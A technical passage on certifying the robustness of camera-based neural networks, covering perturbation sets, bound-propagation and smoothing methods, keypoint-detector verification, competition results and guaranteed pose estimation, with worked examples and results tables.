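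All these sets start from one image. A set of poses doesn't need one:

$$\mathcal{X} = \{C(\xi) : \xi \in \mathcal{E}\}$$

The set can consist of the images that a camera model $C$ produces from a region $\mathcal{E}$ of positions and orientations. A proof over this set covers a region in which the robot operates, which is usually what its owner cares about. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff compute $C$ geometrically from the known shape of a target. In a taxiing benchmark that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe, a neural network generates the image instead. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, plus two variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the environment. In both cases, the set excludes anything the camera model cannot render, such as a vehicle that has strayed onto the runway.

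### Geometric bounds on camera motion

Network verifiers take bounds on pixel values as input, so a range of camera motions, such as all rotations up to 1°, first has to be converted into those bounds. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a 2023 workshop paper, used a dense 3D point cloud of the scene to bound each pixel's value with linear functions of the motion.

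Durand and colleagues avoid the point cloud by assuming that the scene is flat, like a traffic sign or a runway. Two views of a plane are related by a homography, a matrix that maps pixel positions in one view to positions in the other:

$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\, t\, n^{T}\right)K^{-1}$$

$K$ contains the focal length and image centre, $R$ and $t$ are the camera's rotation and translation, and $n$ and $d$ are the plane's direction and distance. The inverse of $H$ maps each pixel to the point in the original image that supplies its value. As the camera turns, the pixel's value traces a curve.

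The method samples the curve and fits straight lines below and above it. These lines may cut through the curve between samples, so they are not yet sound. To correct them, the method uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast the violation $J$ can change. Between samples at $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$, the violation is at most

$$\frac{J(\kappa_0) + J(\kappa_1)}{2} + \frac{L}{2}\,|\kappa_1 - \kappa_0|$$

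Suppose the lower line is too high by 0.01 at 0° and by 0.03 at 1°, and $L$ is 0.1 per degree. The violation between these angles can't exceed $0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07$, so lowering the line by 0.07 makes it sound. If another sample at 0.5° has a violation of 0.02, lowering the line by 0.05 is enough.

On a digit classifier, Durand and colleagues certified 76% of images for sideways rotations up to 1°, 25% up to 5° and none up to 10°. They also tested a network designed to show a pilot whether the runway is visible, which had not been trained for robustness. They certified 16% of its test images for shifts up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations up to 1°. The pixel bounds can include images that no camera movement would produce, so a failed check doesn't prove that a camera movement can fool the network.

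The method also assumes that nothing blocks the view and that the lens distortion is known. Turning the camera brings in parts of the scene that the original photograph doesn't contain, and filling the resulting gap at the image border with black or mirrored content doesn't reproduce what a real camera would show. On small photographs of objects, with rotations up to 2.5°, 34% of images were certified with black filling and 42% with mirrored content.

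### Randomised smoothing

Another way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier $h$ with a classifier $g$ that runs $h$ on many randomly disturbed copies of the input and returns the class with the highest average probability. A small shift of the input barely changes the mix of copies, so a class with a clear lead still has the highest average. The standard version, summarised in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, and its certificate covers a Euclidean ball around the image.

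Randomized smoothing is also harder to use on high-dimensional images. Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, note that strong noise makes the image hard to see, which keeps the certified radius small. If 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, smoothing certifies a radius of about $2.6\sigma$ at 99% confidence, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Covering the Euclidean change of 21 on the megapixel image would then take $\sigma \approx 8$, eight times the range from black to white, while the corresponding change on the 8-by-16 image would take only $\sigma \approx 0.09$.

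Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, avoided this by randomising the camera's motion instead of its pixels. For motion along one axis, the label stays the same for every displacement $\alpha$ with

$$|\alpha| < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$p_A$ is a lower bound on the average probability of the leading class, $p_B$ is an upper bound for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ m, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified displacement is 0.128 m. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula.

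The argument requires two successive motions to combine into one, but ordinary image processing breaks this rule. Because of interpolation and rounding, rotating an image twice by 5° doesn't give exactly the same image as rotating it once by 10° (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020, *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*). *TSS* (2020) shows that shifts add up correctly with mirrored borders but not with black ones. Hu and colleagues avoid both problems by rendering every view anew from a dense point cloud.

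The experiments used 20 objects in a simulated room, with 1,000 random motions per image and 99% confidence. For movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object, the smoothed network correctly labelled and certified 81.7% of test images. This certified accuracy was only about 2 to 5 percentage points below the accuracy without any disturbance, which was 84% to 87% depending on the network.

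The certificate applies to $g$, however, and the original network $h$ may still fail within the certified range. To use the certificate, the robot has to run $g$, drawing and classifying many displaced views for every frame. The certificate is also probabilistic, because the method has to estimate $p_A$ from samples. At 99% confidence, up to 10 of every 1,000 images that shouldn't get a certificate may get one by chance, and a camera at 30 frames per second takes 1,000 images in 33 seconds. More samples can reduce this risk but not remove it, and the 2023 workshop paper cites such false certificates as its reason for using deterministic bounds.

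Hu and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm, with 10 samples per image and no certification. Accuracy under disturbance rose by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, which is at most four images across the 114 test poses. Their method certifies class labels, but a state estimator outputs coordinates. They suggest dividing a continuous output into bins, but didn't test this.

Later work has mainly reduced the computation needed and widened the scope. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) returned to adding random noise to the pixels and bounded the projection error separately. It reached about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the projected images, and an extension needs only a point cloud from a single frame. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends this work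 from perception to the actions a robot computes from its images.

### Matching the set to the hazard

The choice should start with something that could go wrong, such as a loose camera mount that vibrates in flight. The engineer then describes it with as few parameters as possible. Here two rotations may be enough, with a small allowance for sensor noise:

$$\mathcal{X} = \{G^{x_0}(\kappa) + \delta : \kappa \in B,\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

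The next step is to test the set on recordings, for example by photographing the same scenes with the mount clamped and with it loose. For each pair, a program searches $B$ for the rotation that best turns the clamped image into the loose one. If every remaining pixel difference is at most $\epsilon$, the disturbance lies inside the set. Checking the angles alone isn't enough, because a rotation of 0.2° may come with motion blur that the formula leaves out.

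If 940 of 1,000 pairs fall inside, the engineer should report 94% and look at the other 60. If most of them show sun glare, the engineer can add glare to the set or state that the proof excludes it. Raising $\epsilon$ until every pair fits would bring back the impossible images of a large norm ball. If the verifier also certifies the sets around 80% of the clamped images, the proof covers at least 74% of the pairs, since 6% fall outside, 20% have uncertified sets, and the two groups may overlap.

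The recordings for this test must not be the ones the engineer used to choose $B$ and $\epsilon$. They should also come from many flights, because 1,000 frames from one sunny afternoon contain little variety. Even if 300 independent recordings all fall inside the set, the true share outside could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. These percentages don't apply to an attacker, who can choose an image outside the set.

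If a verifier certifies everything, the perturbation set may be too small to matter. Kaulen and colleagues report that the MetaRoom benchmark, which uses the simulated room from 2022, has camera movements as small as 0.00001 m and 0.00025°. The distance is a hundredth of a millimetre, a ten-thousandth of the range in the original experiment, and any real camera mount moves more. Norm balls can also be too small. An 8-bit camera only produces multiples of 1/255, so a ball with $p = \infty$ and $\epsilon$ below 1/255 contains no image that the camera can output except the original.

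If the verifier certifies nothing, either the network is fragile or the set contains impossible images. The engineer can check by running the network on images generated from a grid of real parameter values, such as 100 camera angles within $B$. A failure on one of these images is genuine, as long as the image model is realistic. If the network passes on the whole grid and the verifier's counterexamples look like nothing a camera would record, the set or its enclosure needs tightening. Durand and colleagues certified no images for traffic-sign networks under rotations up to 5° or shifts up to 1 m. They suspected the black borders, replaced them with mirrored content and still certified none, so they attributed the result to the networks. However, many of those runs had reached the time limit, which doesn't show that the networks are fragile.

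## Bounding the output of the perception network

Most tools bound a network's output over the perturbation set using some mix of interval propagation, linear relaxation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound. The faster methods often give bounds too wide to prove robustness, while the exact ones can take too long to run.

### Intervals

A network small enough to check by hand makes the methods easy to compare. Its inputs are $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, which might be two pixel values, and a disturbance can change each by up to 0.1. The network computes

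$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces negative values with 0. The undisturbed output is 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.25, the verifier has to prove that $y \le 0.45$. The lower limit of −0.05 needs no proof because $y$ can't be negative. Running the network on the four most extreme inputs gives 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which looks safe. In a larger network this would prove nothing, because the largest output may occur at an input between the extremes.

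Interval propagation computes lower and upper bounds on the values in the network, one step at a time. Here $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5, so $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0 and 0.4 and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ between −0.2 and 0.2. After the ReLU units, the ranges are 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 0.2, so $y$ is at most 0.6. This bound is above 0.45, so the result is "unknown".

For a whole layer with weight matrix $W$ and constant terms $w_0$, the verifier stores the centre $c$ and radius $r$ of each interval and computes

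$$c' = Wc + w_0, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This costs about as much as running the network twice.

The bound of 0.6 is too high because the two terms can't reach their maxima together. The first term equals 0.4 only if $x_2 = 0.3$, and the second equals 0.2 only if $x_2 = 0.5$. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both terms depend on $x_2$. If $v$ lies between 0 and 0.4, it even puts $v - v$ between −0.4 and 0.4. This kind of error recurs at every layer of a deep network, so the bounds usually become useless after a few layers unless the developers trained the network with them in mind.

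### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the connection by expressing the limits as linear functions of the inputs. The only obstacle is the ReLU. In the example, $x_1 - x_2$ is never negative, so the first unit simply passes its input on. The second unit's input, $b = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, can have either sign, and such a unit is called unstable. The verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If $b$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

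$$\lambda b \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(b) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(b - l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

With $l = -0.2$ and $u = 0.2$, the upper line is $0.5b + 0.1$. Substituting it gives

$$y \le (x_1 - x_2) + 0.5(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.1 = 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 - 0.4$$

The right-hand side is largest at $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, where it equals 0.5. This is better than 0.6, but still above 0.45.

The remaining error comes from the upper line. At $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, $b$ is 0 and the unit outputs 0, while the line is at 0.1. Any straight line that is on or above the ReLU at both $b = -0.2$ and $b = 0.2$ is at least 0.1 at $b = 0$, so choosing a different line would not reduce this error.

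CROWN, the best-known family of such methods, performs the same substitution backwards through many layers. Where a later weight is negative, an upper bound on the output uses the unit's lower line instead of its upper one, and the verifier can choose that line's slope $\lambda$, which affects how tight the bound is. For the second unit alone, $\lambda = 1$ gives a lower bound of −0.2 and $\lambda = 0$ gives the correct 0. As Ladner and colleagues describe in the competition report, a variant called α-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of optimisation that trains networks.

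CROWN requires much more computation than intervals. It needs limits $l$ and $u$ for every unstable unit, and computing each layer's limits takes a separate pass back to the input. For $L$ layers of $n$ fully connected units, this takes on the order of $L^2n^3$ multiplications, while running the network takes $Ln^2$. With 10 layers of 1,000 units, CROWN needs about 10,000 times as many multiplications as running the network. Graphics processors make this manageable, since most of the work consists of large matrix products.

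### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus shared noise terms, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. In the example,

$$x_1 = 0.6 + 0.1e_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.4 + 0.1e_2$$

This form represents weighted sums exactly. The inputs to the two units are $0.2 + 0.1e_1 - 0.1e_2$ and $0.1e_1 + 0.1e_2$. Both contain the same $e_1$ and $e_2$, so the form preserves how the inputs vary together.

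At the unstable unit, the verifier adds a new noise term $e_3$ to cover the gap between the ReLU and a straight line:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b) \in 0.05 + 0.05e_1 + 0.05e_2 + 0.05e_3$$

Adding the output of the first unit gives

$$y \in 0.25 + 0.15e_1 - 0.05e_2 + 0.05e_3$$

so $y$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper limit matches linear relaxation. The enclosure is looser from below, since it allows the second unit to output −0.1, which no ReLU can do.

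Each unstable unit adds a noise term, and the verifier stores a coefficient for every pair of noise term and output. A network with 94,208 outputs and 1,000 noise terms needs about 94 million coefficients. However, one zonotope describes all the outputs together, whereas a CROWN pass bounds only the combinations of outputs specified in advance. This is useful for keypoint detectors, as shown below.

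### Mixed-integer programming

To get an exact answer, the verifier can describe each unstable unit with a switch $d$ that is either 0 or 1. If $z$ is the output of the second unit, the constraints are

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge b, \qquad z \le 0.2d, \qquad z \le b + 0.2(1 - d)$$

With $d = 1$, the constraints force $z = b$ and allow only $b \ge 0$. With $d = 0$, they force $z = 0$ and allow only $b \le 0$. These are the two cases of the ReLU. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which have both continuous and integer variables, then maximises $x_1 - x_2 + z$ and returns 0.4, so the property holds. The engineer can also add the constraint $y > 0.45$ and check whether any solution exists. None does here, which proves the same property.

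Solvers usually start by letting the switches take fractional values. At $b = 0$, a switch of 0.5 permits $z = 0.1$, so the relaxed problem gives a bound of 0.5, the same as linear relaxation. Replacing the limits of −0.2 and 0.2 on $b$ with −1 and 1 would leave the exact answer at 0.4, but it would raise the relaxed bound to 0.9 and give the solver more work. Tools therefore first compute tight limits for every unit with a faster method.

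In the worst case, the solver has to consider every combination of on/off states for the unstable units. Twenty such units give more than a million combinations, and an image network can have thousands.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem only where the cheap bounds are too loose. In the example, the verifier splits on the sign of $x_1 + x_2 - 1$:

- If it is positive or zero, $y = (x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2 - 1) = 2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 0.4.
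- If it is negative or zero, $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is also at most 0.4.

Both cases are below 0.45, so the property holds. The bound is exact because the network outputs 0.4 at $x_1 = 0.7$, $x_2 = 0.3$. If the limit had been 0.55, linear relaxation alone would have proved the property and the verifier wouldn't have needed to split.

A split also rules out some inputs, and excluding them tightens the bounds. On the negative side of the split, $x_1 + x_2$ can't exceed 1, although the original intervals allow 1.2. β-CROWN adds such constraints to the linear bounds with a tunable multiplier, so the verifier doesn't have to call a separate solver for each case.

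The alternative is to split the inputs. Cutting the range of $x_1$ in half and applying linear relaxation gives bounds of 0.33 for the lower half and 0.47 for the upper half. Cutting the upper half again gives 0.38 and 0.44, which completes the proof with three pieces. Input splitting works when few inputs vary. On an image with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds, so verifiers split on ReLU units instead. PyRAT uses both methods, with input splitting for small problems.

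The amount of splitting depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Relusplitter, a program that Li and Nguyen supplied for the 2026 competition, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Choosing a wider network for its accuracy may also weaken the guarantee. Ladner and colleagues include figures for two image classifiers trained to resist changes of up to two grey levels per pixel. The wider one classified 85.4% of undisturbed images correctly, compared with 83.5% for the standard one, but the best verifier certified 60.3% of images instead of 66.0%. The share unresolved after 1,000 seconds rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

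### From heatmaps to keypoints

If a network outputs a distance, the verifier has only one number to bound. Keypoint detectors are harder to bound because their last step picks a pixel. Usually, a backbone network produces one heatmap per keypoint, where each value is a measure of how likely that pixel is to be the keypoint. During training, the target heatmap has a blurred spot at the correct position. In operation, an argmax returns the coordinates of the largest value.

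A small change in a heatmap can move the keypoint a long way. Suppose the value is 0.50 at pixel 10 and 0.48 at pixel 50. Raising the second value by slightly more than 0.02 moves the keypoint by 40 px. Tight bounds on the heatmap therefore don't guarantee tight bounds on the keypoint's position.

The usual solution is to treat the pixels as classes. The engineer marks the allowed pixels around the correct position, and the verifier tries to prove that no pixel outside them can have the largest value. For example, if the correct pixel's value is always at least 0.60 and every forbidden pixel's value is at most 0.55, the keypoint stays within the allowed region. Existing verifiers can check this because it is the same kind of property as a classifier's label staying the same.

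*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) applies neural network verification to segmentation networks, which label every pixel, for an autonomous aircraft that estimates its pose while landing. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts from the pose error that the system can tolerate, converts it into a separate error allowance for each keypoint, and passes the resulting classification problems to off-the-shelf tools.

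Both methods are conservative because they check each keypoint independently. The error allowed in one keypoint must be safe whatever the errors in the others, so it has to be small, even though errors in different keypoints often cancel in the pose calculation. Luo, Wei and colleagues list this conservativeness among the problems for future work.

Luo and Liu illustrate the loss with a 3-by-3 image and two keypoints, one at the centre and one in the top-left corner. The joint tolerance requires the sum of the four coordinate errors to lie between −1 and 1, which permits 30 of the 81 possible combinations of positions. Their example of an independent allowance lets the centre keypoint move one pixel left or right and fixes the other three coordinates, which permits only 3 combinations. A network that produces any of the other 27 would fail the independent check even though it meets the joint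 tolerance.

### Checking all keypoints together

Luo and Liu's method checks the joint tolerance directly. It first encloses all heatmaps that the perturbation set can produce in one zonotope,

$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{C + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \alpha_k G_k : -1 \le \alpha_k \le 1\Big\}$$

where $C$ contains the central heatmap values and each $G_k$ contains the coefficients of one noise term. The joint tolerance is a set of linear inequalities $P\,\delta v \le q$ on the vector $\delta v$ of all keypoint errors.

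A mixed-integer program then looks for a violation. It has to find a heatmap $Z$ in $\mathcal{Z}$ and a set of errors $\delta v$ that breaks at least one of the inequalities. For every keypoint $i$, with correct position $v_i^*$, the heatmap value at the displaced position must also satisfy

$$Z_i(v_i^* + \delta v_i) \ge Z_i(j) \quad \text{for every } j \in S_i$$

$S_i$ is the set of pixels that the joint tolerance allows for keypoint $i$ under at least one choice of errors in the other keypoints. Integer variables select one pixel in each heatmap and record which inequality is violated. These variables encode the argmax and the tolerance, but not the network's ReLU units, which the zonotope already encloses.

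If the program has no solution, the detector is robust on the perturbation set. This is because every image in the set produces a heatmap in $\mathcal{Z}$, so if some image pushed the keypoints outside the tolerance, its heatmap and errors would solve the program.

If the program does have a solution, the detector may still be robust. The zonotope is usually larger than the true set of heatmaps, so the solution may be a heatmap that no image in the perturbation set produces. Similarly, in the two-input network, linear relaxation allowed an output of 0.5 only by letting the second unit output 0.1 when its input is 0. In their abstract, Luo and Liu say that feasibility provides counterexamples, but their method correctly reports such cases as "unknown". If the verifier has kept track of the noise terms that belong to the image, the engineer can reconstruct the image from the solution and run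 the network on it. Only a failure on that image proves that the detector isn't robust.

The 3-by-3 example shows both outcomes. In one case, the correct pixel always has a value of at least −2.0 for the centre keypoint and at least −0.9 for the corner keypoint, while every other pixel in both heatmaps stays at or below −4.9. No other pixel can exceed the correct one in either heatmap, so the program has no solution. In the other case, a different noise term allows the bottom-right pixel to have the highest value in both heatmaps. The four errors are then 1, 1, 2 and 2. Their sum of 6 exceeds the limit of 1, and the solver returns this heatmap.

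Comparisons of this kind also make the program much smaller. If a pixel's highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of an allowed pixel, it can never have the highest value, so the method drops it. In the experiments below, the full program has about 94,200 binary variables, mostly one for each pixel of 23 heatmaps of 64 by 64 pixels. At the loosest tolerance, dropping these pixels reduced the average number of binary variables to 53 when the disturbance lay beside the object and 818 when it overlapped the object.

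### Results on a parked aircraft

Luo and Liu tested the method on photographs of a parked aircraft with 23 keypoints on its surface. The network has 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters. It takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, while the original photographs measure 1,920 by 1,200. If software shrinks the whole photograph, one heatmap pixel covers about 30 by 19 original pixels, so the detector can't locate the keypoints very precisely even in an undisturbed image.

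Each of 200 randomly chosen photographs has disturbed copies, made by pasting in objects found at airports, such as people and vehicles. Each perturbation set consists of all blends of a photograph with one to four of its copies, so it has at most four degrees of freedom, compared with 12,288 for a norm ball.

They stated the tolerance as a pose error and used a linear approximation to convert it into joint limits on the keypoints. The proof covers the keypoint limits, but the step from keypoints to pose remains approximate. For comparison, they also sampled 100 images from each set and recorded whether all of them met the tolerance. The table shows how many photographs passed each check.

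| Disturbance | Rotation and translation tolerance | All 100 samples pass | Joint proof | Independent proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, object beside the aircraft | 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 200/200 | 199/200 | 95/200 |
| | 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 198/198 | 196/198 | 0/198 |
| | 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 190/190 | 136/190 | 0/190 |
| | 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 86/97 | 10/97 | 0/97 |
| Four copies, objects over the aircraft | 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 126/126 | 65/126 | 39/126 |
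| | 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 126/126 | 59/126 | 0/126 |
| | 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 105/115 | 24/115 | 0/115 |
| | 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 36/53 | 1/53 | 0/53 |

The joint check is clearly better than the independent ones, which certify nothing once the tolerance is halved. But the near-perfect results are for a tolerance of 10° and up to 20 m, which is too loose for most robots that have to approach an aircraft. At 1°, the tightest tolerance, the joint check certifies 10 of 97 photographs. The other 103 of the original 200 are excluded because the network misses that tolerance on them even without any disturbance, so the certified share of all photographs is 5%.

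Sampling found no failure on 86 of those 97 photographs. The true number of robust cases is therefore between 10 and 86. Luo and Liu attribute the gap to the loose enclosure of the heatmaps, and the results on looser tolerances support this. However, some of the unresolved photographs may contain failures that 100 samples missed.

Robustness is harder to verify when disturbances overlap the aircraft than when they lie beside it. For photographs with four copies, the method certified 194 of 200 at the loosest tolerance when the objects lay beside the aircraft, and 65 of 126 when they overlapped it. Luo and Liu conclude that the network's output depends mainly on the aircraft and little on the background.

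They obtained similar results for very small changes to the whole image. For brightness changes of up to two grey levels out of 255, the joint check certified 198 of 200 photographs at the loosest tolerance and 7 of 97 at the tightest.

At the loosest tolerance, the joint check took an average of 12 seconds for one copy beside the aircraft and 231 seconds for four copies over it, while the independent checks took 8 and 66 seconds. At the tightest tolerance, the joint check took 9 seconds for one copy beside the aircraft and the independent checks took 26. The joint check's short time here reflects failed certifications, because the solver finishes quickly when it finds a solution, and a solution means that the photograph remains uncertified. The times come from a server with 48 processor cores and eight graphics cards, so the checks are suited to use before deployment and not on each camera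 frame.

### What current verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition is the broadest test of what tools can do. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), Vibecheck 3,108 (92%) and PyRAT 2,679 (79%). Solving an instance means giving either a proof or a counterexample. The organisers counted one incorrect answer for α,β-CROWN and none for the other two. α,β-CROWN combines tuned linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and PyRAT is based on zonotopes. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, uses all the methods in this section. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

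These percentages are a poor guide to camera-based systems. Almost a third of the instances, 1,080, come from a benchmark of small text classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Without them, the three tools solved 91%, 88% and 71%. The benchmarks closest to perception or estimation give a more useful comparison:

| Benchmark and task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
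|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom: classify objects under camera motion | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| YOLO: detect objects | unclear | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 |
| cGAN: estimate the distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| LinearizeNN: steer a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Collins RUL: estimate an aircraft component's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
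| Traffic signs: classify signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 |

The parameter count for YOLO is unclear because Ladner and colleagues' overview lists the network with 1 to 308 inputs, which can't be right for a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels.

The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The largest cGAN network has 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, namely the distance and four values that control the surroundings. The property to be verified resembles a requirement on a state estimator, since the estimated distance must stay close to the distance that produced the image. The competition also included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 instances, but some of them disturb only a single pixel.

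The tools proved robustness for none of the traffic signs, and every instance they solved was solved by finding a counterexample. The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to −1 and 1 to save memory, and the disturbances range from 1 to 15 grey levels per pixel. Finding failures also scales to much larger inputs than proving their absence. On a network with 1.2 million inputs in the competition's second track, the three leading tools solved all six instances by finding counterexamples.

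SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that does not use branch and bound, shows how much that technique contributes. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It proved 8 instances on the YOLO benchmark, compared with 66 for α,β-CROWN, and 120 on a malware benchmark, compared with 121. An engineer can therefore try the basic method first and use heavier computation only on the unresolved instances.

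On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. However, this is the one-grey-level benchmark mentioned earlier, and its creators' filtering makes false proofs hard to detect. The organisers also counted ten incorrect answers from ACT elsewhere. Relying on the remaining 77 proofs would be unwise until another tool confirms them.

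The YOLO result also covers less than a tracker needs. The network has a much smaller backbone than the original YOLOv2 detector, and the property requires only that at least one box still matches the same object with enough confidence. The property does not limit how far the box can move, so it would still hold if a box slid from one side of the car to the other.

An engineer who uses such a detector in a state estimator needs bounds on the confidence and position of every box. Suppose the software discards boxes with a confidence below 0.5. Over the perturbation set, box A has a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9 and a position between 106 and 114 px, while box B has a confidence between 0.3 and 0.6 and a position between 140 and 150 px. The software always keeps box A and may keep box B, so the analysis of the association step must cover both position ranges. If the lower confidence bound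 for A were 0.4, the analysis would also have to include a frame with no detection.

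## Guaranteeing that an estimated pose contains the true one

A perception network can be robust and still report the wrong pose. If a network outputs "10 m" for every image, no disturbance can change its output, so a verifier will certify its stability for any perturbation set, even when the object is 3 m away. Labelled images avoid this problem. Luo and Liu, for example, compare the keypoints predicted under disturbance with the true ones, not with the network's undisturbed output. But the next image the robot takes will have no label, and it probably lies outside every perturbation set the engineer checked.

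A guarantee for new images has to cover poses instead. Let $\Xi$ be the region of poses in which the robot operates, $C(\xi)$ the image that the camera takes at pose $\xi$, and $\mathcal{E}^*(I)$ the set of poses that the estimator returns for an image $I$. The property is

$$\xi \in \mathcal{E}^*(C(\xi)) \quad \text{for every } \xi \in \Xi$$

An estimator that always returns all of $\Xi$ satisfies this, so the returned set must also be small enough to be useful. A proof requires a model of $C$ to connect the image to the pose.

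### Ruling out poses that do not fit the image

In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner and colleagues compute such sets for an event camera that looks at a flat target of known shape, such as a road sign or runway markings. Their method uses no trained network. It describes the target as a union of convex polygons and projects each corner $v$ with a pinhole camera model:

$$\lambda = K\,(R\,v + t), \qquad \text{pixel position} = \left(\lambda_1/\lambda_3,\; \lambda_2/\lambda_3\right)$$

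$K$ is the same matrix as in the homography, and $R$ and $t$ come from the pose. A pixel lights up if a polygon touches it.

An example in which only the distance is unknown shows how the method works backwards from image to pose. Suppose a sign 0.6 m wide faces the camera, centred in the image, and the focal length is 500 px. At a distance of $Z$ metres, the sign's right edge appears $150/Z$ px from the image centre. The engineer divides the distances from 2 to 5 m into four boxes. Before the robot operates, a program computes, for each box, where the edge can appear and an enclosing image that contains every pixel the sign could light up from any distance in the box.

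The robot then takes an image in which the outermost lit pixel is 50 px from the centre. A box is removed if this image has lit pixels outside the enclosing image, or no lit pixels where a corner or edge should be.

| Distance | Possible edge position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.5 m | 60 to 75 px | Removed: no lit pixel where the edge should be |
| 2.5 to 3 m | 50 to 60 px | Kept |
| 3 to 4 m | 37.5 to 50 px | Kept |
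| 4 to 5 m | 30 to 37.5 px | Removed: lit pixels outside the enclosing image |

The last step tightens the remaining boxes. For the box from 3 to 4 m, write $Z = 3.5 + 0.5\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. Two straight lines enclose the edge position $c$:

$$42.85 - 6.25\alpha \;\le\; c \;\le\; 43.75 - 6.25\alpha$$

The pixel at 50 covers positions from 49.5 to 50.5, so $c$ must be at least 49.5. This requires $\alpha \le -0.92$, or $Z \le 3.04$ m. The same calculation for the box from 2.5 to 3 m gives $Z \ge 2.95$ m. The certified set is therefore 2.95 to 3.04 m, slightly wider than the exact answer of 2.97 to 3.03 m because the lines only approximate the curve.

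The full method does this with six-dimensional boxes. Each box has six variables like $\alpha$, and the enclosure of every corner uses the same six. A limit on a corner's position in the image therefore becomes a limit on the pose, and combining the limits from all corners gives the final set. The method keeps track of the shared variables with polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes to curved sets. It splits a box further when the straight-line approximation is too inaccurate.

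Ladner and colleagues prove that the returned set contains the true pose if that pose lies in $\Xi$ and the camera model is correct. Each step removes only poses that could not have produced the image. The engineer can include uncertainty about the focal length or the target's dimensions by replacing these numbers with sets.

The theorem assumes an image without noise, and noise can make the method exclude the true pose. The budget of $\tau$ wrong pixels assumes that the target's edges stay lit. In the example, if the sign is 3 m away but the outermost lit pixel is at 48 px because the pixels beyond it stayed dark, the method will infer a distance of at least 3.05 m and exclude the true one. Extra lit pixels are less harmful near a corner, where they only enlarge the set. But the published check removes a box as soon as one lit pixel falls outside the enclosing image, so a single false event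 could remove the correct box. To allow for $\tau$ wrong pixels, the check has to tolerate up to $\tau$ lit pixels outside that image.

### How small the certified sets are

The tests used 100 simulated runway images for each of three targets and 138 real images of a road sign. A motion-capture system supplied the true poses for the real images. The certified set contained the true pose every time. The table gives averages and expresses set sizes as shares of the pose region's volume.

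| Target | Boxes prepared | Boxes left after the checks | Final set size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway number "30", simulated | 5,979 | 42 | 0.16% | 2.8 s |
| Runway letter "R", simulated | 3,966 | 29 | 0.30% | 2.1 s |
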